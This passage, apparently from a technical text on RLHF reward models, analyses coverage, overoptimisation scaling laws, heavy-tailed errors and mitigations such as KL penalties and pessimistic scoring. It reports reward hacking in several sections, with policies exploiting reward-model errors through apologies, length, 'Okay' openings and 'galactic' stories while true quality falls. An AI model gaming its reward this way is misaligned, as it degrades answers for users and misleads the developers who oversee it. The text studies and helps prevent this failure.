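where π is the policy being optimised and μ is the distribution that supplied the compared responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the largest ratio over all prompts and responses as a measure of coverage. If that maximum is *C*, the average size of the reward errors under π is at most *C* times the average under μ.

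Best-of-*N* sampling keeps the ratio low. A response can win only if it appears among the *N* draws, so its chance of winning is at most *N* times its chance of appearing in a single draw.

The KL divergence follows from a similar argument. Let *u* be the share of the policy's output that scores below a given response. Ignoring ties, best-of-N multiplies the response's probability by *N·u^(N−1)*. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. The average of log *u* over those responses is −1/*N*, which gives

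KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For *N* = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. For the 1,024 draws that Kim and colleagues use, it is 5.93, as they report. If the policy often repeats the same response, the true divergence is lower.

Best-of-N therefore lets a developer preview the effect of optimisation with little compute. The reward model scores 16 responses, and a labeller compares the highest-scoring one with another response drawn at random from the policy. With the six equally likely responses, one chosen by the true reward would win about 83% of these comparisons. The reward model with an offset of 6 nearly always selects B1, which wins only about 42%, so optimising against this reward model would make the policy worse.

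The preview also finds errors that ordinary samples miss. If B responses make up 1% of the policy's output but the reward model scores them highest, best-of-16 sampling selects one 15% of the time, and sampling with *N* = 256 does so 92% of the time.

Other studies also look for errors among high-scoring responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of learned and true rewards, because comparing only their averages misses discrepancies at the high end, which have a larger effect on the policy. *Whether or Where?* (2026) takes a fixed pool of candidate responses and checks how well their ranks by learned reward match their true quality.

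Which test pairs are most informative depends on the optimisation method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted regret under best-of-N better when the pairs set middle-ranked responses against lower-ranked ones. Under PPO, accuracy on pairs of high-ranked and middle-ranked responses predicted it better. They suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the reward model's accuracy on the best responses matters more.

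Reinforcement learning also has no limit like *N* on the density ratio, and a small KL divergence doesn't provide one. KL divergence averages over the policy's responses, so a response with probability *p* under the policy and density ratio *R* contributes only *p* · log *R*. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with a KL divergence of ε can have a density ratio as large as e^(ε/p).

Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in 2.2 million attempts, and optimisation raises its probability to 1%, a density ratio of 22,000. If the policy otherwise stays the same, the KL divergence is only 0.09. That is a twentieth of the value for best-of-16, even though no ratio under best-of-16 can exceed 16. Even a best-of-1,024 test would include this response in only about one set in 2,150. To find it, the developer would have to train the policy for a while and then sample from it. For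 each sampled response, the developer can compute the probability under both policies and inspect the largest ratios as well as the average.

The density ratio can be low even when no comparison links the groups. Optimisation with an offset of 6 gave group B 95.3% of the probability, but the largest density ratio among the six responses was only 3.8. The labelled data contained every response, but no comparison between an A and a B. The test with labels on selected responses would still reveal the problem.

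### Agreement between reward models

One test that needs no new labels is to train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training pairs, and compare their rewards. The models should roughly agree on the margin between two responses if the labels determine it, but can disagree if the labels leave it open, because their starting parameters differ.

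How much two reward models disagree is a poor guide to how wrong they are. In the earlier example with padded long answers, the true weight on "is long" was −6, but no label affected the learned weight. Suppose one training run starts this weight at 0.5 and another at −0.5, and both learn the correct weight of 1 on correct statements. The two models agree on every within-group margin and differ by 1 on every cross margin, so a developer who compares margins can locate the gap. But their cross margins are wrong by 6.5 and 5.5, and both models put all nine cross pairs in the wrong order. A developer who compared only their rankings would see perfect agreement. If regularisation then shrank both models' weights on "is long" to 0, the difference in margins would disappear too.

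Reward models that start from the same base model share most of their features, so they tend to score responses that their comparisons didn't cover in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the uncertainty estimated from a group of reward models was only weakly related to their errors. The researchers who ran them attributed this partly to the similarity of models fine-tuned from one language model. Shared errors also limit the use of such groups to penalise the policy during training, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

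Training reward models from different base models makes the test stronger. A developer who used only Llama-based or only Gemma-based reward models would not have seen the differences that Christian and colleagues found. Developers can also train two networks to disagree as much as possible outside the training pairs, as Pukdee and colleagues do to estimate the connectivity degree. Training with different seeds reveals disagreement only by chance. With any of these methods, disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says that experiments using a reward model in place of human labellers may not carry over to real settings. One reason it gives is that reward models are substantially correlated with each other.

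### A distance between reward functions

If the true reward is available, as in a simulated task, a developer can compare the learned reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid judging a reward by the policy trained on it. A good reward can look bad if training fails. A bad reward can also look good. Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes, and the learned reward swaps the ranking of the middle and worst outcomes. The agent still goes to the best outcome, but if that becomes unreachable, it goes to the worst.

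EPIC first removes differences that can't affect the best policy. In a task with many steps, let Φ assign any number to each state, and let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state *s* to state *s′* leaves the best policies unchanged. EPIC cancels such terms by combining the reward with averages over other states and actions. It then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it to

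distance = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The correlation depends on a coverage distribution, which sets how often each move counts. For a choice among responses to a single prompt, the adjustment only removes a constant, so the distance is easy to compute for the six responses. If the coverage distribution contains only the A responses or only the B responses, the distance between the true reward and the reward with an offset of 6 is 0. If it weights all six equally, ρ is −0.54 and the distance is 0.88. So the distance can miss the same gap as held-out accuracy.

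Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits regret, but their bound is proportional to a factor *K*. For every move, *K* must be at least the ratio of how often the best policy for either reward makes that move to how often the coverage distribution includes it, so *K* is another limit on a density ratio. They recommend a coverage distribution that spreads widely over plausible moves and leaves out unlikely ones, because including unlikely moves makes *K* larger than necessary.

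Nobody has the true reward for human preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest training reward models with different techniques or data, then clustering them by their distance from one another. Models in a larger cluster are more likely to be correct. However, reward models built on the same base model could form a large cluster because they share an error, so this method works best when the base models differ too.

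### Benchmark scores and the trained policy

Benchmarks include responses from many models, so they can reveal gaps in a reward model's training coverage that held-out pairs from the same dataset cannot. Several studies have measured how well benchmark scores predict the quality of a policy after it is optimised against the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tests, which included mathematics, code and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the responses because most responses from stronger models were correct, which left the reward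 models little to choose between.

The researchers also trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models. Its average result on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Nine reward models built on Tulu 3 8B models, with training prompts that matched those used in PPO, had benchmark scores from about 50 to 69. The trained policies nevertheless all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The table sets one of these nine beside a reward model with the same preference data and training settings but a different base model:

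| Base of the reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The Llama-based reward model did better on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but PPO training against it hardly improved the policy. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. One possible explanation is that best-of-16 can only choose among responses the policy already writes, while PPO can make much rarer ones common. The experiment doesn't establish this, since nobody labelled the responses PPO produced. The researchers recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own family.

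Two more studies compared benchmark scores with results after reinforcement learning. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models and GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It compared a multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, with its own cultural benchmark, CARE. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that give written reasons before choosing a response. It compared ordinary accuracy with a score that also depends on whether the reasons are sound.

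The table gives squared correlations (r²), the share of the variation in results that a straight line through the scores accounts for.

| Study | Score | Result it should predict | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Its own accuracy | Best-of-16 performance | 0.76 |
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench accuracy | Regret after best-of-N | 0.57 |
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench accuracy | Regret after PPO | 0.41 |
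| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | M-RewardBench accuracy | Quality after GRPO | below 0.1 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | CARE accuracy | Quality after GRPO | above 0.6 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Performance after RLHF | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy and reasons on HelpSteer3 | Performance after RLHF | 0.90 |

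The figures are not directly comparable, because a correlation depends on how much the reward models differ. The 113 models in *RewardBench 2* cover a wide range of scores, whereas those in *R-Align* all had accuracies between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, which makes a low correlation likely. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that predicts the results of full training runs from tasks that need less compute. It reports that, among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. The highest correlations in the table also come from the developers of the measures, so independent tests would be more convincing.

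Kim and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how the choice of test responses matters. They compared 16 ways of building a test from the same mathematics problems, using 14 reward models. They measured over-optimisation as the gap between a model's learned reward and the true accuracy as *N* rose to 1,024. This took over 500,000 evaluations per model, so a test that could predict the result with far fewer evaluations would be valuable.

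The test's r² with over-optimisation was 0.03 when the correct answers were human solutions and the incorrect ones came from GPT-4 without RLHF. It was 0.82 when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step and the incorrect answers came from randomly chosen models. Adding more incorrect answers helped only if they were varied. Three stylistic variants of one GPT-4o answer gave an r² of 0.21, while three answers from different models gave 0.92. The test that best predicts over-optimisation may not best predict the trained policy's quality. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for over-optimisation reached only 0.74 for the results of PPO, while another exceeded 0.83.

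The choice of test prompts also matters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with regret on mathematics under best-of-N. The correlation was at most 0.34 for accuracy on any other category. Under PPO, accuracy on the matching category was no longer the best predictor, perhaps because training on one type of prompt affects the others.

A reward model can also order responses correctly and still train a policy badly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that the rewards for the policy's own responses must vary too. If a reward model ranks 16 responses correctly but its scores differ by only 0.01, reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from them. A developer should check the spread of the rewards before blaming poor results on coverage.

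### Symptoms and likely faults

| Symptom | Likely coverage fault |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on held-out pairs, low accuracy on cross pairs | No comparisons link the groups, so the offset is arbitrary |
| High accuracy on cross pairs only when the shorter answer is better | The linking comparisons nearly all favour short answers |
| High accuracy on ordinary samples, but best-of-16 choices lose to random ones | A rare kind of response receives too high a reward |
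| Different seeds agree within groups but give different margins across them | The labels leave the weight of some feature undetermined |
| Different seeds agree, but different base models do not | The base model's features fill a gap in the labels |
| Good results with best-of-N, poor results with PPO | PPO reaches responses or prompts that the comparisons represent poorly |
| Small KL divergence, but very large density ratios for a few responses | The policy favours responses that were almost absent from the labelled data |

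## How the learned and the true reward diverge under optimisation

Optimisation makes responses more common when the reward model scores them highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the error in its score is positive. Even if the errors average zero over everything the policy could write, they average above zero over the responses that optimisation selects. Errors tend to be largest where labels are missing, so a very high score there is more often a mistake.

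### Selecting responses for their errors

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward is the true reward plus an error. For 95% of the responses, which resemble ones that labellers compared, the error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 5% are unlike anything in the comparisons, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. In both groups the errors average zero and are independent of the true reward.

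The learned rewards of covered responses have a variance of 1.04, of which the true reward accounts for 1. A covered response with a learned reward of *s* therefore has an average true reward of *s*/1.04. For uncovered responses the variance is 5, of which the true reward again accounts for 1, so the average true reward is *s*/5. A learned reward of 4 corresponds to an average true reward of 3.8 for a covered response and 0.8 for an uncovered one.

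About one in 27 uncovered responses scores above 4, compared with one in 23,000 covered responses. Uncovered responses make up a twentieth of the total, but above that score they outnumber covered ones by 44 to 1. The table shows what best-of-N sampling then selects.

| N | Winner is uncovered | Average learned reward | Average true reward | True reward with uncovered responses barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
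| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 33% | 2.70 | 1.74 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 48% | 3.17 | 1.68 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 5.03 | 1.13 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 6.79 | 1.36 | 3.76 |

In the table, the learned reward keeps rising with *N*, while the true reward peaks near *N* = 50 and then falls by about a third. The uncovered responses have little effect at *N* = 10, but at *N* = 1,000 they eliminate almost two thirds of the available gain. Making them rarer would only delay the fall, because they would still appear in larger samples.

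In the last row, the true reward has started to rise again. By then nearly every winner is uncovered, but a fifth of its learned reward is still real, so the true reward rises slowly with the learned one. It would not pass its earlier peak until *N* exceeded 200,000. This slow recovery depends on the errors being normally distributed and on uncovered responses being as good on average as the rest. If many of them were garbled or off topic, the true reward would fall further.

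### Curves measured with a stand-in for people

Measuring the fall with human labellers would take many labels at every stage of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

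Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and *R* the gain in the large model's score. The curves that fitted were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each reward model. The first term describes the early gains and the second the growing loss to errors. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(a/b − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. If both peaked at a KL divergence of 6, best-of-N would have lost its whole gain at 24 and reinforcement learning at 44.

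The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to *N* = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to *N* = 60,000. This makes the formula more credible than a good fit alone would. They doubt the other formula near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. Both best-of-N constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every size and only *b* changed. More data also raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation, though the effect did not follow as clean a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the final score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

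A larger policy gained less from optimisation, perhaps because it was better to begin with, but it did not over-optimise more. The true scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is little guide to a safe limit for the other.

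The researchers also considered whether ordinary noise could explain the curves. If the errors were independent of the true reward and followed a single normal distribution, the true reward would always rise with the learned reward, only more slowly. The measured curves fall, so at least one of those conditions doesn't hold. In the example above, the errors are independent of the true reward, but they are a mixture of small and large errors rather than normally distributed, which is enough to make the true reward fall.

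### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

The missing rule for data size is the subject of more recent work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat alignment as choosing among many responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A given response suits a given prompt with probability *p*. If the developer has *M* comparisons and allows a KL divergence of *K*, no policy can have an expected gain above

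σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first limit holds because a policy that ignores the labels gains nothing on average, and moving a KL divergence of *K* away from it can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2*K*). For the second limit, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected gain from picking the best of those 2*pM* responses.

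The smaller limit applies. If *p* is one tenth, 3,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and 300,000 support at most 4.7. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by less than a third, and the KL divergence worth allowing rises only from 6.4 to 11. Optimisation beyond that point can only exploit errors in the learned reward, because the comparisons provide no more information.

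Noise in the labels lowers the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee, but not this ceiling. To come close to the ceiling, their proof uses a small comparison graph in which labellers compare every pair of responses. With 300,000 comparisons, the graph can include 774 responses. When *K* and *M* are large, the guaranteed gain is below the ceiling by a factor of about √2.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 separate pairs per prompt. Growth with the square root of log *M* fitted the results closely, with an r² of 97% to 99%, and much better than growth with *M* or its square root. This is a modest test, because both alternatives rise far faster than any logarithm. Notably, the rule held even though the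 pairs shared no responses, the opposite of the design in the proof. The networks must have generalised from one pair to another, which the theory does not account for.

The theory also assumes an ideal policy that gives no credit to responses that were never compared. A trained reward model gives these responses whatever score its features produce, and the policy acts on that score. So as optimisation continues, the theoretical ceiling on true reward flattens, while the true reward in practice can fall.

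The problem also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred such policies' responses to the human answers in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula above fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for response length did not remove the fall in win rates and may have made it worse.

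### Errors with heavy tails

The recovery in the last row of the first table is for normal errors. For other errors, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With light-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks at least exponentially with their size, weakening the KL penalty eventually gives optimal policies with arbitrarily high true reward. When the probability shrinks more slowly (heavy-tailed errors), some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward while their true reward is no better than the starting policy's.

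A simple construction shows why the KL penalty fails. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, and the errors are independent of the true reward. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. Let the policy pick one of those responses 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average learned reward rises by about 100 or more, but its KL divergence is only

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log 0.99 = 0.22.

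The same gain takes even less KL divergence when the errors are larger. If, 0.01% of the time, the policy picks responses with errors above a million, the learned reward again rises by about 100, at a KL divergence of 0.003. The true reward doesn't change, because responses with huge errors are, on average, no better or worse than others. Raising a normally distributed score by 100 standard deviations would take a KL divergence of 5,000, by the limit of σ√(2*K*).

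Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that optimisation can make the true reward arbitrarily high. The true reward must also have no upper limit, and the errors must not counteract it. If the error in each score were minus twice the true reward, the learned reward would be the true reward with its sign reversed, and optimisation would favour the worst responses, however light the tails.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of actual reward models, by adapting a method that searches over text, and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that later sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. Even for present reward models, the finding is only partly reassuring, because the guarantee applies to the far end of the curve and real optimisation may stop earlier, in the dip. The errors in the first example also have light tails, yet a developer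 who stopped at *N* = 1,000 would get 1.13 instead of 3.16.

### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that making the reward model accurate before optimisation begins prevents this divergence in one sense but not in another. They measure accuracy by the model's expected error on the fixed distribution that supplied its training data. Their result concerns the worst case and sets aside other problems with learning from preferences to isolate the effect of optimisation.

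Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. For any given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But how low the error must be depends on the distribution, and however small the error is, there are distributions under which a reward model with that error can still produce a policy with high regret.

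A choice among responses to one prompt shows how both statements can hold. Let *ε* be the average size of the reward error on the data, and let *m* be the rarest response's share of the data. If the response with the highest learned reward is chosen, the regret is at most the sum of the errors on that response and on the truly best one. Each of the two makes up at least *m* of the data, so this sum is at most *ε*/*m*. The developer can therefore make the regret as small as they like by reducing *ε* while *m* stays fixed, but a smaller *m* allows a larger regret at the same *ε*.

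For example, suppose one harmful response has a true reward of −10, all others have 0, and the harmful response makes up 0.01% of the data. The reward model gives it a score of 1 and scores every other response correctly. Its average error is only 11 × 0.0001, or 0.0011, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful response, and its regret is 10. To rule out a regret above 1 on this distribution, the developer would need an average error below 0.0001.

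For language models, *m* is so small that the guarantee is useless in practice. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Fluri and colleagues attribute the mismatch between error and regret mainly to the shift in distribution that policy optimisation causes.

The guarantee is even weaker for preference data, because it depends on the error in each response's reward, and comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. In the six-response example with an offset of 6, the regret was 3 even though the error on the compared pairs was zero.

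### Missing coverage, noise and mistaken preferences

When the learned reward rises while quality falls, the developer still has to find the cause. Suppose a policy has learned to apologise in every answer because the reward model overrates apologies. The cause may be missing coverage, with labellers having seen apologies only in refusals of harmful requests, where they preferred the polite refusal to the curt one. Because they never compared apologetic and plain answers to ordinary questions, the reward model applied the same preference to those answers, where it doesn't hold. Training the reward model on such comparisons fixes the problem.

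The same fault can come from noise on pairs that labellers did compare. Suppose they compared just five pairs of equally good answers, where one answer in each pair contained an apology. The answer with the apology would win all five comparisons by luck with probability 1 in 32. If the answers also differ in a thousand other irrelevant ways, each covered by five comparisons, around 31 of those features will be in the preferred answer every time by luck, and optimisation will favour all of them. Collecting more labels on the same kinds of pair would fix this, but adding new kinds of response would not.

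Random labelling mistakes do less harm as the number of labels grows. If labellers prefer the better response 88% of the time and a fifth of the labels are then flipped, 73% of the labels still favour the better response. The margin that the reward model learns shrinks from 2 to about 1, but the order of the responses stays correct. Evenly spread noise also doesn't make the true reward fall as optimisation increases. If the learned reward of every response in the first example had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true reward of the response chosen from 10, 100 and 1,000 would be 1.38, 2.24 and 2.90. An actual fall in true reward is therefore a reason to look for a cause other than this kind of noise.

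Finally, labellers may prefer answers with apologies even when the apologies make the answers worse. The learned reward then matches the true reward, which by definition reproduces the labellers' preferences, but optimising it lowers the quality that the developer wanted. More coverage makes the reward model favour apologies more consistently. To correct this, the developer has to change the labellers' instructions, choose labellers who can judge the content, or measure results in some other way.

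To tell the causes apart, a developer can pair the policy's highest-scoring apologetic answers with plain ones and collect new labels. If labellers prefer the plain answers, the reward model has misjudged these pairs, and the developer can check whether its training data contained few such pairs or none. If labellers prefer the apologetic answers but specialists rate them as worse, the error comes from the labellers' preferences.

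Low accuracy alone is weak evidence of noise. Oprea and Bâra (2026, *Preference learning in shades of gray*) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF. None reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Oprea and Bâra attribute this to subtle and inconsistent labels, and warn that reward models may learn to favour longer or politer answers. But the best score rose to 0.84 when they gave the models four extra features (length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt), so unpredictable noise can't have caused the part of the shortfall that these features removed.

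*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model as the judge, which ruled out two of the causes by design. The labels contained no random mistakes, and the same model labelled the pairs and judged the final responses. The true score still fell, so the remaining possible causes are missing information in the comparisons and a reward model too small to represent the judge's preferences. Results improved with more data and with larger reward models, which suggests that both causes contributed.

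### Apologies, galaxies and "Okay"

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy picked up the pattern and kept using it to get inflated rewards until training collapsed. The paper lists length, markdown formatting and emojis as other patterns that policies exploit.

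Length is a less obvious case because some of the improvement is real. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with ordinary reinforcement learning, its responses became 43% longer on average. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose by 10.2 percentage points, but only 6.4 points after the benchmark's correction for length.

They also sorted responses by hand into exploited and normal ones and compared the hidden features that a language model computes for them. Average similarity was 0.67 among exploited responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. The exploited responses therefore formed a distinct group, as expected if optimisation had moved the policy into a region that the labels covered poorly. This alone doesn't establish missing coverage, since responses that labellers wrongly like could also form a group.

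Baldo and colleagues tracked two policies over 200 steps of training against a reward model alone. One wrote a counsellor's replies to patients, and the other wrote short stories. Both policies' learned rewards kept rising, while their benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The counselling policy's score on MindEval, which uses simulated patients and a scale of 1 to 6, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The story-writing policy's benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100. Language models judged both benchmarks, but two other judges found the same decline in counselling.

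In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, over 90% of replies contained at least one of 20 patterns that another language model had flagged in a parallel run, and the average reply contained more than four. These patterns included asking several questions at once and explaining how an exercise works without being asked. When one patient wrote only that irritation "Kinda took over", the policy answered with a long recap, three bulleted exercises and two questions. Another patient said that praying was all they could do. The reply opened with "Okay, I hear you", repeated the patient's worries and ended by asking whether to change the subject or keep going.

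The stories converged on one theme, and by the end of training almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The flagged patterns included stakes that grew far beyond the prompt, as when a sheep was described as a "world anchor" that prevents the destruction of continents. The policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored, also became repetitive. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

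The counselling reward model had an accuracy of 78.5% on held-out pairs, so the usual test did not reveal its faults. Some of these could come from missing coverage. The policy's final replies combined several patterns, and the psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model may rarely have compared such replies. Other faults could come from the preferences themselves, because a psychologist reading a single reply may see a thorough recap as attentive. Retraining on about 15,000 extra pairs aimed at the known patterns did not prevent a new decline, and most of the patterns that appeared afterwards were different.

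Opening replies with "Okay" doesn't fit any of the three causes neatly. As Baldo and colleagues point out, one reply that begins this way is harmless, and a labeller comparing two single replies has no reason to object. The problem is how often the policy does it, which no reward for a single response can measure. They therefore tried letting the policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, so that the reward model received each reply along with the earlier ones. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. A longer conversation can show that the policy repeats itself there, but not that it opens thousands of other conversations the same way.

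## Keeping optimisation within the labelled responses

The KL penalty requires the least extra work because most RLHF training already includes it. The alternatives take more work: pessimistic scoring requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, ensembles require several reward models, and direct methods replace the reward model. Each also gives up some improvement that a correct reward model would have delivered.

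### What the KL penalty protects

The penalty, *β* times the KL divergence, limits how far the policy can go. The reference policy pays nothing, so the optimised policy can only beat it by gaining at least that much in learned reward. If every learned reward lies between −*R* and *R*, the gain is at most 2*R*, and therefore

KL ≤ 2R/β.

Song and colleagues use this bound in their analysis of RLHF. The optimal policy also gives no probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, because it only rescales the reference policy's probabilities.

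The KL penalty helps when the reward model overrates a rare kind of response. Suppose the reference policy writes a B response once in 1,000 attempts, and the learned reward wrongly adds 3 to group B. With *β* = 1, the odds of a B response rise by a factor of *e³*, or about 20, so B's share becomes only 2% and the error does little harm. With *β* = 0.3, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and B's share becomes 96%.

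If the reference policy often writes responses from both groups, the penalty gives no such protection. The table compares a correct reward model with one that has the offset of 6, using the six equally likely responses from earlier.

| *β* | KL divergence (both models) | True reward, correct model | True reward, offset of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.84 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 2.43 | −0.28 |
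| 2 | 0.30 | 1.77 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.20 |
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two policies in each row have the same KL divergence, because the offset places B as far above A as it should be below. A developer who monitors the divergence would therefore see nothing unusual. With the faulty model, every value of *β* in the table leaves the policy worse than it started. Raising *β* from 0.5 to 1 lowers the true reward, and raising it further only brings the true reward back towards its starting value of 0.5. The KL penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reference policy is likely to write, which makes the learned reward reliable only if labellers compared those responses with one another.

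The last rows also show that if the reward model was correct all along, raising *β* from 1 to 5 loses 1.36 of the 1.93 that optimisation would have gained. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes a reward model of its own, similarly argues that methods that hold the policy close to the preference data often miss much of the possible improvement.

### Lowering uncertain scores

The KL penalty treats all departures from the reference policy alike, whether or not labels support them. Pessimism instead lowers a score according to how little the labels say about it. Zhu and colleagues give a precise version for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

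1. Fit the weights ŵ to the comparisons in the usual way.
2. Find the region of weights that the labels cannot rule out at a chosen level of confidence.
3. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward over all the weights in that region.
4. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

For linear rewards, step 3 has a formula. Let φ_π be the average features of the policy's responses and *v* the features of a baseline, and write *u* = φ_π − *v*. The pessimistic score is

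u · ŵ − f · √( uᵀ (Σ + κI)⁻¹ u ).

Σ is the matrix, introduced in the discussion of linear rewards, of feature differences in the compared pairs. *I* is the identity matrix, and κ is a small constant that makes the inverse exist. The radius *f* of the confidence region shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The square-root term in the formula is large when the policy differs from the baseline in ways that the two responses in a compared pair rarely did.

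Without pessimism, the choice can lose at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many labels there are. Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has four responses and two features that affect the reward. We can call the features "is long" and "has an example", with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Of *n* comparisons, *n* − 1 are between the two long responses, and one is between a long response and a short one.

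The short response is better by 1, so it has a 27% chance of losing that single comparison. If it loses, the plain estimator's only label about length favours long answers. The fitted weight on length then rises to about 1.36, where the assumed limit on the size of the weights stops it. The table shows the result for *n* = 10,000, assuming that the weight on examples has been learned correctly. Here *f* is 2.5/√*n*, just large enough for the region to include the true weights.

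| Response | True reward | Plain estimate | Uncertainty penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with example | −0.9 | 1.46 | 2.5 | −1.04 |
| Long, no example | −1 | 1.36 | 2.5 | −1.14 |
| Short, no example (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, with example | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The plain estimator picks the long response with an example and loses 1.0 of true reward, while the pessimistic estimator picks the best response. More labels shrink the penalty for the short response with an example, but not for the long responses, because still only one comparison involves length.

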